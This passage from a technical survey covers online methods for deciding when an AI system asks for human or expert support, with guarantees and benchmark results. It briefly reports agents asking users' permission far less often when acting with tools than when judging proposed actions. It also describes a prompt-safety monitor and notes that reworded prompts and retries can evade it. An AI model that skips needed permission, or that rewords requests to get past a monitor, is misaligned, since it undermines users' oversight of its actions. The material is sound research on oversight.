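A model's judgments about when to ask can still differ from its behavior. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, short scenarios in which an agent might need the user's permission. All ten asked less often when they carried out the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate of asking was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. The scenarios also concern whether an agent needs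 permission, which is a separate question from whether support would help.

On the same benchmark, equivalent wordings of the question changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 points, although the largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was only 4.2. An operator who uses stated confidence should therefore fix the prompt and treat any edit to it as a shift in the scores. The three models that Pochampally tested also made the right decision at least 97% of the time when a written rule settled the matter, which is encouraging for a system in which the threshold determines the decision and the agent only has to follow it.

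Telling a model that asking for help is penalized is a poor substitute for setting a threshold. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could consult an expert in exchange for a score penalty. At the highest penalty, asking was certain to lose points, yet they asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of questions. Introducing a small penalty even made four models ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. But all seven asked more when they were less confident. Their confidence was therefore of some use for ranking the questions, and a threshold can correct how often they ask, which was badly wrong.

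Tests on current agents should include a control that asks for help at random. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) does this in a setup where Gemini 3 Flash can consult Gemini 3.1 Pro up to four times per task. The learned version chooses when to consult, while the control consults at random at the same rate. If the learned version does no better, the benefit comes from the advice rather than its timing.

### Predicting need is easier than predicting benefit

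*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let seven models decide when to search the web while describing people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for accuracy without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. When it chose for itself, it searched 32% of the time and still scored 0.85. Searching on the right 39% of questions, chosen with hindsight, would have given 0.94.

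Wu and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the hidden states of the six open models. The networks predicted fairly well whether a model needed help, meaning its unaided answer would be poor, and for most models they were more accurate than the model's own report. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) and *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that a linear probe can often detect this need from hidden states, even when the agent fails to act on it. But Wu and colleagues' networks for predicting whether the tool would help were unreliable.

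This is a caution for the learned scores in SOS, which have to predict benefit. When benefit means turning a wrong answer into a right one, its probability is a product:

$$v(x)=\Pr(\text{draft wrong})\times\Pr(\text{supported answer right, given that the draft is wrong}).$$

The hidden state mainly predicts the first factor, need. If the second factor is about the same for every case, ranking by need works as well as ranking by benefit. If it varies, a need score sends support cases that it is unlikely to help. The second factor averaged 68% for Gemini-2.5-Flash on diagnoses but only 17% for Qwen-2.5-7B, so support would not have helped in most of the cases where Qwen needed it.

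Calling a tool whenever the model is predicted to need it can even lower accuracy. On arithmetic word problems with very large numbers, a Mistral model that chose when to use a calculator did so 5% of the time and got 51% right. When a need predictor was used to decide instead, the model used the calculator 43% of the time and got 43% right, presumably because it handled the tool badly.

SOS trains its score on observed benefit, so it can learn the second factor if the embedding contains the relevant information. Operators can help by adding facts about the support to the input, such as which tables the database holds or which specialist is on duty.

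### Faster learning under stronger assumptions

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a system can gain by using each human answer more fully. Its system, CARE, makes yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a workplace video shows a hazard, and passes uncertain cases to a person. Like the anchored score, CARE adds a learned correction to the model's own estimate on a transformed scale. It also corrects the decision itself. It uses a Gaussian process, which applies what it learns from one case to similar ones and tracks how uncertain it still is.

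On the workplace videos, with a 5% limit on the overall error rate, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to a person. A method that calibrated a threshold on the model's uncorrected confidence sent 57.1%. When both methods used the model's own stated confidence, which was too high, the simpler method's query rate rose by 28 percentage points, while CARE's stayed about the same. Across four datasets, CARE reduced human queries by 25% to 81% compared with the alternatives.

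CARE also limits the error probability at every step, whereas SOS limits only a long-run average. But CARE assumes that cases are independent draws from one fixed population and that the person is always right. An operator who can't assume a stable population can still use CARE's Gaussian process as a score for SOS. Doing so gives up the probability bound at each step but keeps the long-run limit on missed support.

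## Limiting wrong approvals and wrong rejections together

A system that checks proposed work can act alone by approving a step that passes a quick check, or by rejecting a step and asking for another attempt. It can also ask for support, which here means a reliable check, such as an expert's review, that settles the matter. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani and colleagues study this three-way choice and limit wrong approvals and wrong rejections at the same time.

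The cheap check gives each step a score $w$ between 0 and 1, and high scores mean that the step looks right. The reliable check therefore helps most in the middle of the range, not at the top as with the earlier scores. Let $r_t$ be 1 if the reliable check would approve step $t$ and 0 if it would reject it. The two error rates are

$$\text{wrong-approval rate}=\frac{\#\{t:\ \text{approved on the cheap check},\ r_t=0\}}{\#\{t:\ r_t=0\}},$$

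$$\text{wrong-rejection rate}=\frac{\#\{t:\ \text{rejected on the cheap check},\ r_t=1\}}{\#\{t:\ r_t=1\}}.$$

"Wrong" means that the reliable check would have disagreed, so neither rate counts that check's own mistakes.

Both rates have the same form as the missed-support rate. The share of approved steps that are wrong is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common wrong steps are.

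The two limits need not be equal. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that later reasoning can build on a wrongly approved step, whereas after a wrong rejection the system can often just try again. But their theory of learned step checkers also shows that allowing one more wrong approval can sometimes prevent any number of wrong rejections. Suppose a checker is told in advance that exactly one of 100 kinds of step is wrong, and is told after each decision whether the step was correct. If it must never approve a wrong step, it may have to reject all 99 good kinds before it can identify the wrong one. If it is allowed one wrong approval, it can approve every step until that mistake reveals the wrong kind, and it never rejects a good step.

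### Why two thresholds are enough

Suppose a wrong approval costs as much as $C_A$ reliable checks and a wrong rejection as much as $C_R$. Suppose also that the score is calibrated, so that 80% of the steps with a score of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score. The expected costs for a step with score $w$ are then

- 1 for a reliable check
- $C_A(1-w)$ for approving it
- $C_R\,w$ for rejecting it.

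The best policy picks the smallest of the three. Approval becomes steadily cheaper as the score rises and rejection steadily more expensive, so the system should reject below $1/C_R$, approve above $1-1/C_A$ and pay for a reliable check in between. Its average cost per step is

$$E\big[\min\{1,\ C_A(1-w),\ C_R\,w\}\big].$$

With $C_A=10$ and $C_R=4$, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.90. A step that scores 0.60 has an expected loss of 4 if approved and 2.4 if rejected. Both exceed the loss of 1 from checking, so the step is worth checking. If the losses from mistakes are small enough that $1/C_R$ exceeds $1-1/C_A$, there is no middle region and the system never needs the reliable check.

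If an operator sets limits on wrong approvals and wrong rejections instead of costs, applying the earlier knapsack argument twice shows that the same kind of policy is optimal. The system approves the highest-scoring steps until it reaches the limit on wrong approvals, rejects the lowest-scoring steps until it reaches the limit on wrong rejections, and checks the rest. Two thresholds are still optimal without full calibration if the true chance that a step is right rises with its score, though their positions change.

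### Calibration and sharpness

A calibrated score can still be useless. Kiyani and colleagues call a score sharp if it is usually close to 0 or 1, and the saving depends on both calibration and sharpness. This invented example has 1,000 steps, half of them right, with the same costs and thresholds as above.

| Cheap check | Reliable checks | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
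| Calibrated but not sharp: every step scores 0.50 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Calibrated and sharp: half score 0.95, half 0.05 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 350 |
| Sharp but not calibrated: the same scores, but 70% and 30% are right | 0 | 150 | 150 | 2,100 |

In the last row, the system acts on scores that are far too confident, and the total cost is more than twice that of checking every step. If the scores had been accurate, at 0.70 and 0.30, the system would have checked every step at a cost of 1,000.

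### The SSV algorithm

Nobody can assume that a cheap check is calibrated, or that it stays calibrated as the problems change. The online method, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), therefore learns both thresholds as it runs. It keeps an approval threshold $\lambda_A$ and a rejection threshold $\lambda_R$, with $\lambda_R\le\lambda_A$. On each round:

1. The system receives a proposed step and its cheap score $w_t$.
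2. If the score is above $\lambda_A$, the system approves the step, except that with a small probability it calls the reliable check instead.
3. If the score is below $\lambda_R$, it rejects the step, with a similar exception.
4. If the score is in between, it always calls the reliable check.
5. Whenever it calls the reliable check, it follows the verdict and updates the thresholds.

The random checks in the outer regions serve the same purpose as in SOS. With $p_t$ as the probability of a reliable check on that round, the updates are

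$$\lambda_A\leftarrow\max\Big\{\lambda_R,\ \lambda_A+\frac{\eta}{p_t}(1-r_t)\big(\mathbf 1\{w_t>\lambda_A\}-\alpha\big)\Big\},$$

$$\lambda_R\leftarrow\min\Big\{\lambda_A,\ \lambda_R+\frac{\eta}{p_t}\,r_t\big(\beta-\mathbf 1\{w_t<\lambda_R\}\big)\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target for wrong approvals and $\beta$ the target for wrong rejections. Wrong steps move only the approval threshold, and right steps move only the rejection threshold. With both targets and both exploration rates at 10% and a step size of 0.05, a reliable check has these effects:

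| Score of the step | Chance of a reliable check | If the step is wrong | If the step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the approval threshold | 10% | Approval threshold rises by 0.45 | Rejection threshold rises by 0.05 |
| Between the thresholds | 100% | Approval threshold falls by 0.005 | Rejection threshold rises by 0.005 |
| Below the rejection threshold | 10% | Approval threshold falls by 0.05 | Rejection threshold falls by 0.45 |

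The thresholds gradually move towards each other, shrinking the region that needs reliable checks, until a random check finds a mistake and pushes one of them back out. The maximum and minimum in the updates, called a projection, stop each threshold where it meets the other. Otherwise the thresholds could cross, and some scores would qualify for both approval and rejection.

### The guarantee, and whether the projection breaks it

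Let $N_0$ be the number of wrong steps in the run, $N_1$ the number of right ones, and $q$ the lowest exploration probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the wrong-approval rate is at most $\alpha+\Delta(N_0)$ and the wrong-rejection rate at most $\beta+\Delta(N_1)$, where

$$\Delta(N)=\frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{qN}}+\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{3qN}.$$

At 95% confidence and with the settings in the table, the margin is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong steps and 9.9 points after 10,000. This is about half the margin for SOS because SSV counts every wrong step above the approval threshold as an error, even if a random check catches it, so the proof needs only one martingale for each error rate.

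With the projection, the threshold does not always move by the amount in the update, so the updates no longer telescope exactly. The appendix to *When to Trust the Cheap Check* replaces the equality with an inequality. A maximum is never smaller than either of its parts, so the approval threshold always ends up at least as high as the plain update would have put it. If $\hat e_t$ is the plain movement divided by $\eta$, then

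$$\sum_{t=1}^T\hat e_t\le\frac{\lambda_{A,T+1}-\lambda_{A,1}}{\eta}.$$

The proof requires this direction because it gives an upper bound on the number of wrong approvals. The same reasoning applies to the rejection threshold, with the direction reversed. In both cases, the projection can only make the system more cautious.

The proof also needs the thresholds to stay within a fixed range. The appendix shows that a plain update can overshoot the interval from 0 to 1 by at most one step, but it doesn't discuss how the projection affects this limit. For their extension of SSV, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, prove by induction that both thresholds stay in the range, since the projection only ever sets one threshold to the value of the other. A shorter argument is that a threshold that stops early ends up between its old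 value and the value the plain update would have given it, and both are in the range.

The projection removes any lower limit on the error rates, so both rates can stay below their targets indefinitely when the thresholds meet. This is harmless because the middle region is then empty and only the random checks remain.

For adaptive streams, the proof has the same gap as the SOS proof, and the same repair replaces $\log(4/\delta)$ with $\log(4T/\delta)$. In a run of 20,000 steps, half of them wrong, this widens the margin from 9.9 to 17.8 points.

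### Sudoku and maths

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, where a single wrong digit usually ruins the puzzle. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, a DeepSeek model estimated the chance that the digit was right, and a program that knew the solution served as the reliable check.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
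| SSV, both targets 0.1% | 43.1% | 3.31 |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, both targets 3% | 42.7% | 2.14 |
| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, both targets 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap check alone | 33.6% | 0 |

Even with perfect checking, the system solves fewer than half the puzzles, because a check can reject a wrong digit but can't supply the right one. Running the reliable check on every step raises the share of puzzles solved by 10.6 percentage points over the less reliable check alone. With 1% error targets, SSV kept 90% of that gain using 54% of the reliable checks, and with 3% targets it kept 86% using 40%. Tightening the targets from 1% to 0.1% took more reliable checks and solved no more puzzles. The theorem couldn't have certified a 0.1% target anyway, because at an exploration rate of 10%, reducing its margin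 to 0.1 points would take almost 90 million wrong steps.

GPT-4o-mini proposed complete answers to maths problems from the MATH dataset until the system approved one or ran out of attempts. The DeepSeek model was again the cheap check, and GPT-4o was the reliable one, comparing answers with the answer key. On the hardest level, SSV solved 60% of problems with 2 reliable checks per problem, while using the reliable check on every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8. SSV therefore used 29% fewer reliable checks but lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, a much worse trade-off than on Sudoku.

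With 5% targets, the final error rates came close, ranging from 4.3% to 5.3% on maths and reaching 5.4% and 5.3% on Sudoku. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds differed across tasks and targets, and some thresholds started close to where they ended. In the Sudoku run with 5% targets, the approval threshold moved only from 0.95 to 0.988. On a new task, the thresholds would probably take longer to settle.

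### What makes the saving large or small

The quick check explains most of the difference between easy and hard problems. The last column of this table is a new calculation that uses the expected squared error of a calibrated score $w$, which is $w(1-w)$.

| MATH level | Answers right | Average distance of the score from 0.5 | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | Squared error | Squared error if calibrated |
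|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 0.467 | 88% | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 82.7% | 0.448 | 84% | 0.128 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 0.358 | 74% | 0.203 | 0.107 |

The scores were sharp on the easier levels but overconfident on all three. On level 2, scoring every answer 0.922 would have given a squared error of 0.072, lower than the model's. The assumption behind the two-threshold theorem therefore failed in the paper's own data. SSV still worked because, as in SOS, only the order of the scores matters in the long run.

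The amount of checking that remains depends on that ranking and on the targets. The next table shows the estimated share of answers that fall between the thresholds, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal spread and that there is no exploration.

| Both targets | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 9% | 27% |
| 10% | 25% | 35% | 54% |
| 5% | 44% | 54% | 72% |
| 1% | 74% | 81% | 91% |

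By this estimate, a preliminary check as good as the one on level 5 avoids less than a tenth of the reliable checks at 1% targets. An operator who needs limits this strict should improve the preliminary check first. Exploration adds reliable checks to all of these figures, because the system also checks some answers in the outer regions.

An inaccurate initial check also makes errors harder to control, at least on short runs. Hajihashemi and Shen ran SSV with two small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, as the initial checks and a target of 20% for both errors. On 400 maths problems with up to five answers each, the wrong-approval rates were 77% and 58%. Both models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The rates were also above target on logic puzzles, trivia and algebra. These results do not necessarily contradict the theorem, because its upper bound on the wrong-approval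 rate is 89% with 500 wrong answers, an exploration rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01.

Their method keeps separate thresholds for each of the two cheap checks and learns which check to use. It also adjusts the score based on how many of the generator's other answers agree. It met both targets on all four tasks at a lower total cost, and on maths it solved 73% of problems, compared with 68% and 70% for SSV with either model. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of switching between models from that of the agreement signal. An operator could add the agreement signal to ordinary SSV without changing its guarantee.

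## Working with outcomes that are missing, late or unreliable

So far, we have assumed that a system that asks for support learns immediately and correctly whether the support helped. Feedback is often worse in practice, because a reviewer may take a week to answer, users rate only some of the answers they get, and automatic judges make mistakes. The table lists the common cases. $T$ is the number of rounds, and the gap is the distance between the long-run error rate and its target.

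| What the operator learns | What changes in the method | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome, at once | Nothing | The gap shrinks as $1/T$ on any stream |
| The true answer, but only if the prediction included it | The system draws its threshold at random and favours thresholds with low past losses | The gap shrinks as about $1/\sqrt T$, with high probability |
| Only whether the answer it gave was right | As above, and the system works out what some other thresholds would have lost | It limits the selective error rate, with a gap of about $1/\sqrt T$ |
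| Outcomes at random times | The system divides each update by the probability of seeing the outcome | The gap shrinks as $1/T$ on average over runs, but more slowly if outcomes are rare |
| Every outcome, but late | The system updates when the outcome arrives | The gap grows with the longest delay |
| Reports that are sometimes false | The system ignores reports that cannot be true | A lasting error remains unless the two kinds of false report balance |
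| Nothing about its solo actions | The system queries at random | The gap shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$ on average over runs |

SOS also belongs in the last row, although its ordinary calls give it some information as well.

### When nobody ever grades a decision

Skalse and colleagues study the strictest form of this problem. On each round, the system either makes a decision and never gets feedback on it, or queries the true label and makes no decision. Their algorithm is online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ).

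A decision here is a set of possible labels. A classifier gives every label a probability, and the set contains each label whose probability is within $m$ of the highest. At $m=0$ the set usually holds one label, and at $m=1$ it holds them all. OCPQ doesn't move a single threshold up and down. It keeps a list of candidates for $m$, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, and scores each by the reward it would have earned:

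$$R_t(m)=\begin{cases}1-m(1-\beta) & \text{if the set contains the true label,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The operator chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A higher value puts more weight on including the true label and less on keeping the sets small. A query receives a reward of zero. Each round goes as follows.

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, the system queries the true label.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\eta Z(m)}$, where $Z(m)$ is the estimated total reward of candidate $m$ so far, and outputs the corresponding set.
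3. After a query, it adds $1-\frac{1-R_t(m)}{\varepsilon}$ to every $Z(m)$. After a decision, it adds 1 to every $Z(m)$.

One query grades every candidate, because the label shows which sets would have contained it. The estimate is right on average:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1+\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac{1-R_t(m)}{\varepsilon}\Big)=R_t(m).$$

Adding 1 for every candidate after a round that nobody graded doesn't change their relative weights. It also keeps every addition at or below 1, which the proof requires.

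Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta=0.75$ and six candidates. A query reveals a label that only sets with $m\ge0.4$ would have contained.

| Candidate | Reward | Added to its estimate | Loss of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0 | −9 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −1 | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 2.0% |

Leaving out the true label therefore costs a candidate far more than returning too large a set.

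### From regret to coverage

Regret is the total reward of the best single candidate, chosen with hindsight, minus the reward the system earned. If $|M|$ is the number of candidates, Skalse and colleagues prove that the expected regret of OCPQ is at most

$$\frac{\ln|M|}{\eta}+\varepsilon T+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,T.$$

The first term is the price of starting without knowing which candidate is best. The second is the reward lost on queries, and the third comes from noise in the estimates, which gets worse as queries become rarer. Choosing $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ and $\eta=T^{-2/3}\sqrt{\ln|M|}$ balances them and gives

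$$T^{2/3}\big(2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1\big).$$

An operator cares about coverage, the share of rounds on which the system outputs a set that contains the true label. The candidate $m=1$ always contains it and earns $\beta$ on every round, so the best candidate earns at least $\beta T$. The system's own reward is then at least $\beta T$ minus its regret. Since it can earn at most 1 per round, and only when its set contains the true label, the expected coverage is at least

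$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

With six candidates, the subtracted term is 37 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, 17 after 10,000 and 3.7 after a million. In the version of the bound that holds in 95% of runs, not just on average, the term is still 12 points after a million rounds. Even with $\beta=1$, where the reward no longer favours small sets, guaranteeing an expected coverage of 95% takes about 400,000 rounds. The definition is somewhat pessimistic, though, because it counts every query as a failure even if a person then supplies the right answer.

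Actual coverage is usually well above the bound, so the sets are larger than necessary. A second version of OCPQ therefore adjusts $\beta$ as it runs. It works in periods, each as long as all the earlier ones combined, and uses the queries to estimate the coverage so far. If the target is 90% and the estimate is 94%, it sets $\beta$ to 0.86 for the next period, so that the earlier coverage and the new period's coverage average 90%. In tests on image classifiers, this brought coverage closer to the target and made the sets smaller.

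### Why the rate cannot improve

In a partial monitoring game, a player's moves determine both its reward and what it observes. Skalse and colleagues rely on a classification by Lattimore and Szepesvári, who showed that the best possible worst-case regret in any finite game of this kind is zero or grows as $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$. It grows as $\sqrt T$ if the player can compare good moves by playing good moves, and as $T^{2/3}$ if the player can learn only through moves that never give the best reward. A query in OCPQ is such a move, because its reward is zero and some candidate always has a higher one. Therefore, no algorithm can improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate, except when $\beta=1$ and returning every label is optimal.

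The exponent comes from the same trade-off that sets the query rate. Making $n$ queries reduces reward by about $n$, and choosing between candidates with only $n$ labels can reduce it by about $T/\sqrt n$ over the run. The total reduction is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, and it is then also of order $T^{2/3}$.

Choosing when to query doesn't change this, because the worst stream can make all rounds look alike, which makes every query equally informative. Uneven querying also adds noise. The noise term depends on the average of one over the query probability, which is 10 for a constant 10% but 13.3 for a system that alternates between 5% and 15%. Skalse and colleagues use this to show that, for a given number of queries, a constant rate minimises their upper bound. Their result applies only to that bound, but the partial-monitoring result covers every algorithm. Well-timed queries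 can still help if the stream has a pattern.

OCPQ takes its weights from label-efficient prediction, which Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz studied in 2004. Their forecaster also queries at random, but unlike OCPQ, it can act and query in the same round.

Learning from one-sided feedback, as the spam filter described earlier must, is known as apple tasting, a problem Chase and Mehalel trace to a paper from 2000. The name refers to an inspector who can tell whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a class of rules learnable if some algorithm's average regret goes to zero on every sequence despite this restriction. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it takes cases from a pool, as a system with a backlog could.

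Asking for support is closer to tasting an apple than to querying in OCPQ. Some cases need a call anyway, so the operator gets some of the information without extra calls. An operator whose calls serve both purposes can therefore hope to learn faster than OCPQ allows.

### Monitoring prompts with 5% of the labels

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ as a safety monitor for prompts sent to a language model. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on ordinary prompts to classify each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts but 59% on prompts rewritten to hide their purpose.

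OCPQ queried the labels of about 4.9% of 8,584 ordinary prompts and 5.4% of 6,404 rewritten ones, or roughly 420 and 345 labels. Adaptive conformal inference, an older method tested for comparison, received every label and also had 2,141 calibration prompts. At equal coverage the older method returned smaller sets, but the difference was surprisingly small given how few labels OCPQ used. The paper plots this comparison but doesn't list the values.

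The number of candidates mattered more. On the rewritten prompts with $\beta=0.75$, going from 8 to 64 candidates cut the average set size from 5.75 labels to 2.99, while coverage fell from 77.6% to 72.1%. With 64 candidates, the theorem guarantees an expected coverage of only about 48%. A set of three labels is also awkward for a monitor, because it may contain both "safe" and a kind of risk, and the operator needs a rule for that case.

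The guarantee covers only oblivious streams, meaning those that don't respond to the monitor's decisions. This limits its use for prompt monitoring, because a user whose prompt is blocked can try another wording. The test didn't include such users. It presented each collection of prompts in random order, so the difficulty came from differences between the training data and the stream.

The bound on expected coverage still holds on adaptive streams, however. The analysis here is new. The step from regret to coverage compares the system only with the candidate $m=1$, which gets $\beta$ on every round whatever the stream does. The estimates also remain right on average as long as the stream fixes each case before the system tosses its coin for that round. But the comparison with the best candidate in hindsight becomes hard to interpret, because a system that had used that candidate throughout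 might have met different cases.

### When the system learns whether its answer was right

A user's thumbs-down shows that an answer was wrong, but not whether support would have corrected it. An operator can therefore use this feedback to limit the selective error rate, but not missed support. Lee and colleagues limit the selective error rate this way for a chatbot that answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise says "I don't know". The chatbot receives ratings only for the answers it gives.

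Their method, ExAUL, also keeps weights on a list of candidate thresholds (1,000 in the experiments) and learns from a loss that combines errors with unhelpfulness. With a 10% target and 10,000 rounds, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.11 for "I don't know" and 0.99 for a wrong answer. One candidate always produces "I don't know", so its loss is 0.11 per round. A system with low regret cannot have a much higher average loss than that, so if it answers every question, it can be wrong on only about 11% of them, plus its regret per round. The extra percentage point over the target is $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ rounds, so it shrinks in longer runs.

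A single rating gives information about many candidate thresholds. If the chatbot answered with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same answer and rating. If it declined at that confidence, it would also have declined under every threshold above 0.7, with a known penalty. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. It reduces the regret bound from order $\sqrt{T|\mathcal H|\ln|\mathcal H|}$ to order $\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal H|}$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 32. The rate is better than in OCPQ because answering is both useful and informative.

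The bound holds with high probability, even on adaptive streams, but it is loose. After 30,000 questions at 95% confidence, it allows the error rate to exceed the target by 7.5 percentage points if the chatbot answers everything and by 14 if it answers half. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target, GPT-5.4 was wrong in about 11% of the answers it gave with ExAUL, compared with 19% when it always answered. On a harder stream of 60,000 questions, 80% of them from the more difficult of two collections, the error rate was 13.8%. This is well over the target but within the bound, which allows an excess of at least 5.3 points on that stream.

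*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* uses the same approach when the system outputs a set of labels and learns the true label only if the set contains it. Knowing the true label lets the method evaluate every candidate threshold, but after a miss it can evaluate only some of them, because any threshold that gives a smaller set would have missed too. The method builds on EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for choosing among options when the data may change in response to its choices.

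The published lemma linking regret to the miss rate cannot by itself bound how far the miss rate exceeds the target, because one of its correction terms equals that excess. A direct argument, new to this report, does give a bound if we ignore the penalty for large sets, which the method makes small in long runs. With a 10% target, the loss is 0.19 for a set that contains the label and 0.91 for one that misses it. The threshold that returns every label always has a loss of 0.19, so every miss adds 0.72 to the regret, and the miss rate is at most the regret per round divided by 0.72. In the limit, this pushes the miss rate towards zero rather than just down to 10%, so the sets may end up larger than the target requires.

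### Outcomes at random times

Sometimes the operator sees only a random sample of outcomes, regardless of what the system does, as when a hospital reviews a random tenth of all diagnoses. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) handles this by dividing the update of adaptive conformal inference by the probability of seeing the outcome. SOS makes the same correction for its own random calls.

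In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) add prior knowledge about where the scores are likely to fall. They tested the method on using radio signals to locate devices in three buildings, with a target error rate of 10% and 2,400 cases. The system received half of the outcomes in one building, 30% in another and 10% in the third. The error rate converged to the target, while that of a Bayesian method without a long-run guarantee ended above it.

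These guarantees hold on average over which outcomes the operator sees, and a single run can miss the target by more. With a 10% target, a 10% chance of seeing each outcome and a step size of 0.05, the average error rate over 10,000 rounds is within 0.3 percentage points of the target. But a single run typically deviates by 0.9 points, calculated the same way as for SOS.

The correction also fails if the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome. Suppose users rate 20% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones, and the operator assumes one rate for both. The threshold stops moving on average when 10% of the ratings are negative, and by then 31% of the answers are wrong. If users instead rate 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the true error rate settles at 2.7% and the system is needlessly cautious. Having someone grade every answer in a small random sample avoids both problems.

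### Late outcomes

If every outcome arrives eventually, the system can apply each update on arrival. In their background analysis, Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that the gap is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\frac{d_{\max}+1}{T}$$

for scores between 0 and 1, where $d_{\max}$ is the longest delay in rounds. With a step size of 0.05 and delays of up to 100 rounds, that is 1.2 points after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.2 without delay.

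The average can hide large swings in the threshold. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that the threshold can overshoot because the system makes several predictions before it sees the effect of an update. This is worse in SOS because the steps after a random find are large. With the usual settings, one find lowers the threshold by 0.40. Suppose the threshold is 0.605 and three random calls find a benefit before the first result comes back. The threshold then drops to −0.595, and it takes 119 useful calls to climb back to 0. Until then, the system asks about everything. A smaller step size is the obvious remedy. A late update must also use the probability of asking and the threshold from the original round, not the current ones.

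There are several other ways to handle delay:

- *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) sets a maximum delay of $D$ rounds and discards later outcomes. The step-size terms in its guarantee grow by a factor of $D$. Discarding could mislead an operator if the hardest cases take longest to review.
- *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an update that includes a prediction of the errors still to come.
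- Skalse and colleagues run $n$ copies of OCPQ in turn if labels arrive up to $n$ rounds late. Each copy has its answer before its next round. The regret bound grows by a factor of $n^{1/3}$, so a delay of eight rounds doubles it.

Waiting for an outcome can use up resources. A clinic can follow only so many patients at once, and an annotation team can keep only so many questions open. Wang and Simeone assume that the system can track at most $K$ cases at a time and loses any outcome that arrives for a case it isn't tracking. Always tracking the $K$ most recent cases works badly, because the system then receives only the outcomes that arrive quickly.

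Their method tracks each new case with a fixed probability and keeps it until the outcome arrives. It divides the resulting update by that probability. A high probability brings in more outcomes but fills the places more often, and the system loses any case that arrives when all the places are full. With the best probability, the expected gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+(2e+1)\Big(\frac{d_{\max}}{T}\Big)^{K/(K+1)}.$$

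For a million rounds and delays of up to 100, the second term is 6.4 points with one place, 0.64 with three and 0.16 with nine. Tracking every case could take 101 places. In general, a number of places proportional to $\ln(T/d_{\max})$ is enough to match the rate of a system that tracks every case.

Wang and Simeone tested this by outlining tumours in 2,151 medical images, with a target of missing 10% of tumour pixels and outcomes arriving 32 images late on average. Tracking the most recent cases reached the target only with eight or more places, and with one place the system missed nearly every tumour pixel. Random tracking moved towards the target even with one place and reached it faster with more. With 32 places, a version that used the distribution of the delays produced outlines as small as those of a system that tracked every case.

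Assuming that delays are independent can weaken control of the error rate. In an image classification test where slow and fast periods alternated, a version that made this assumption let the error rate approach twice its target, while the version that needs to know only the longest possible delay stayed close to the target.

### False reports

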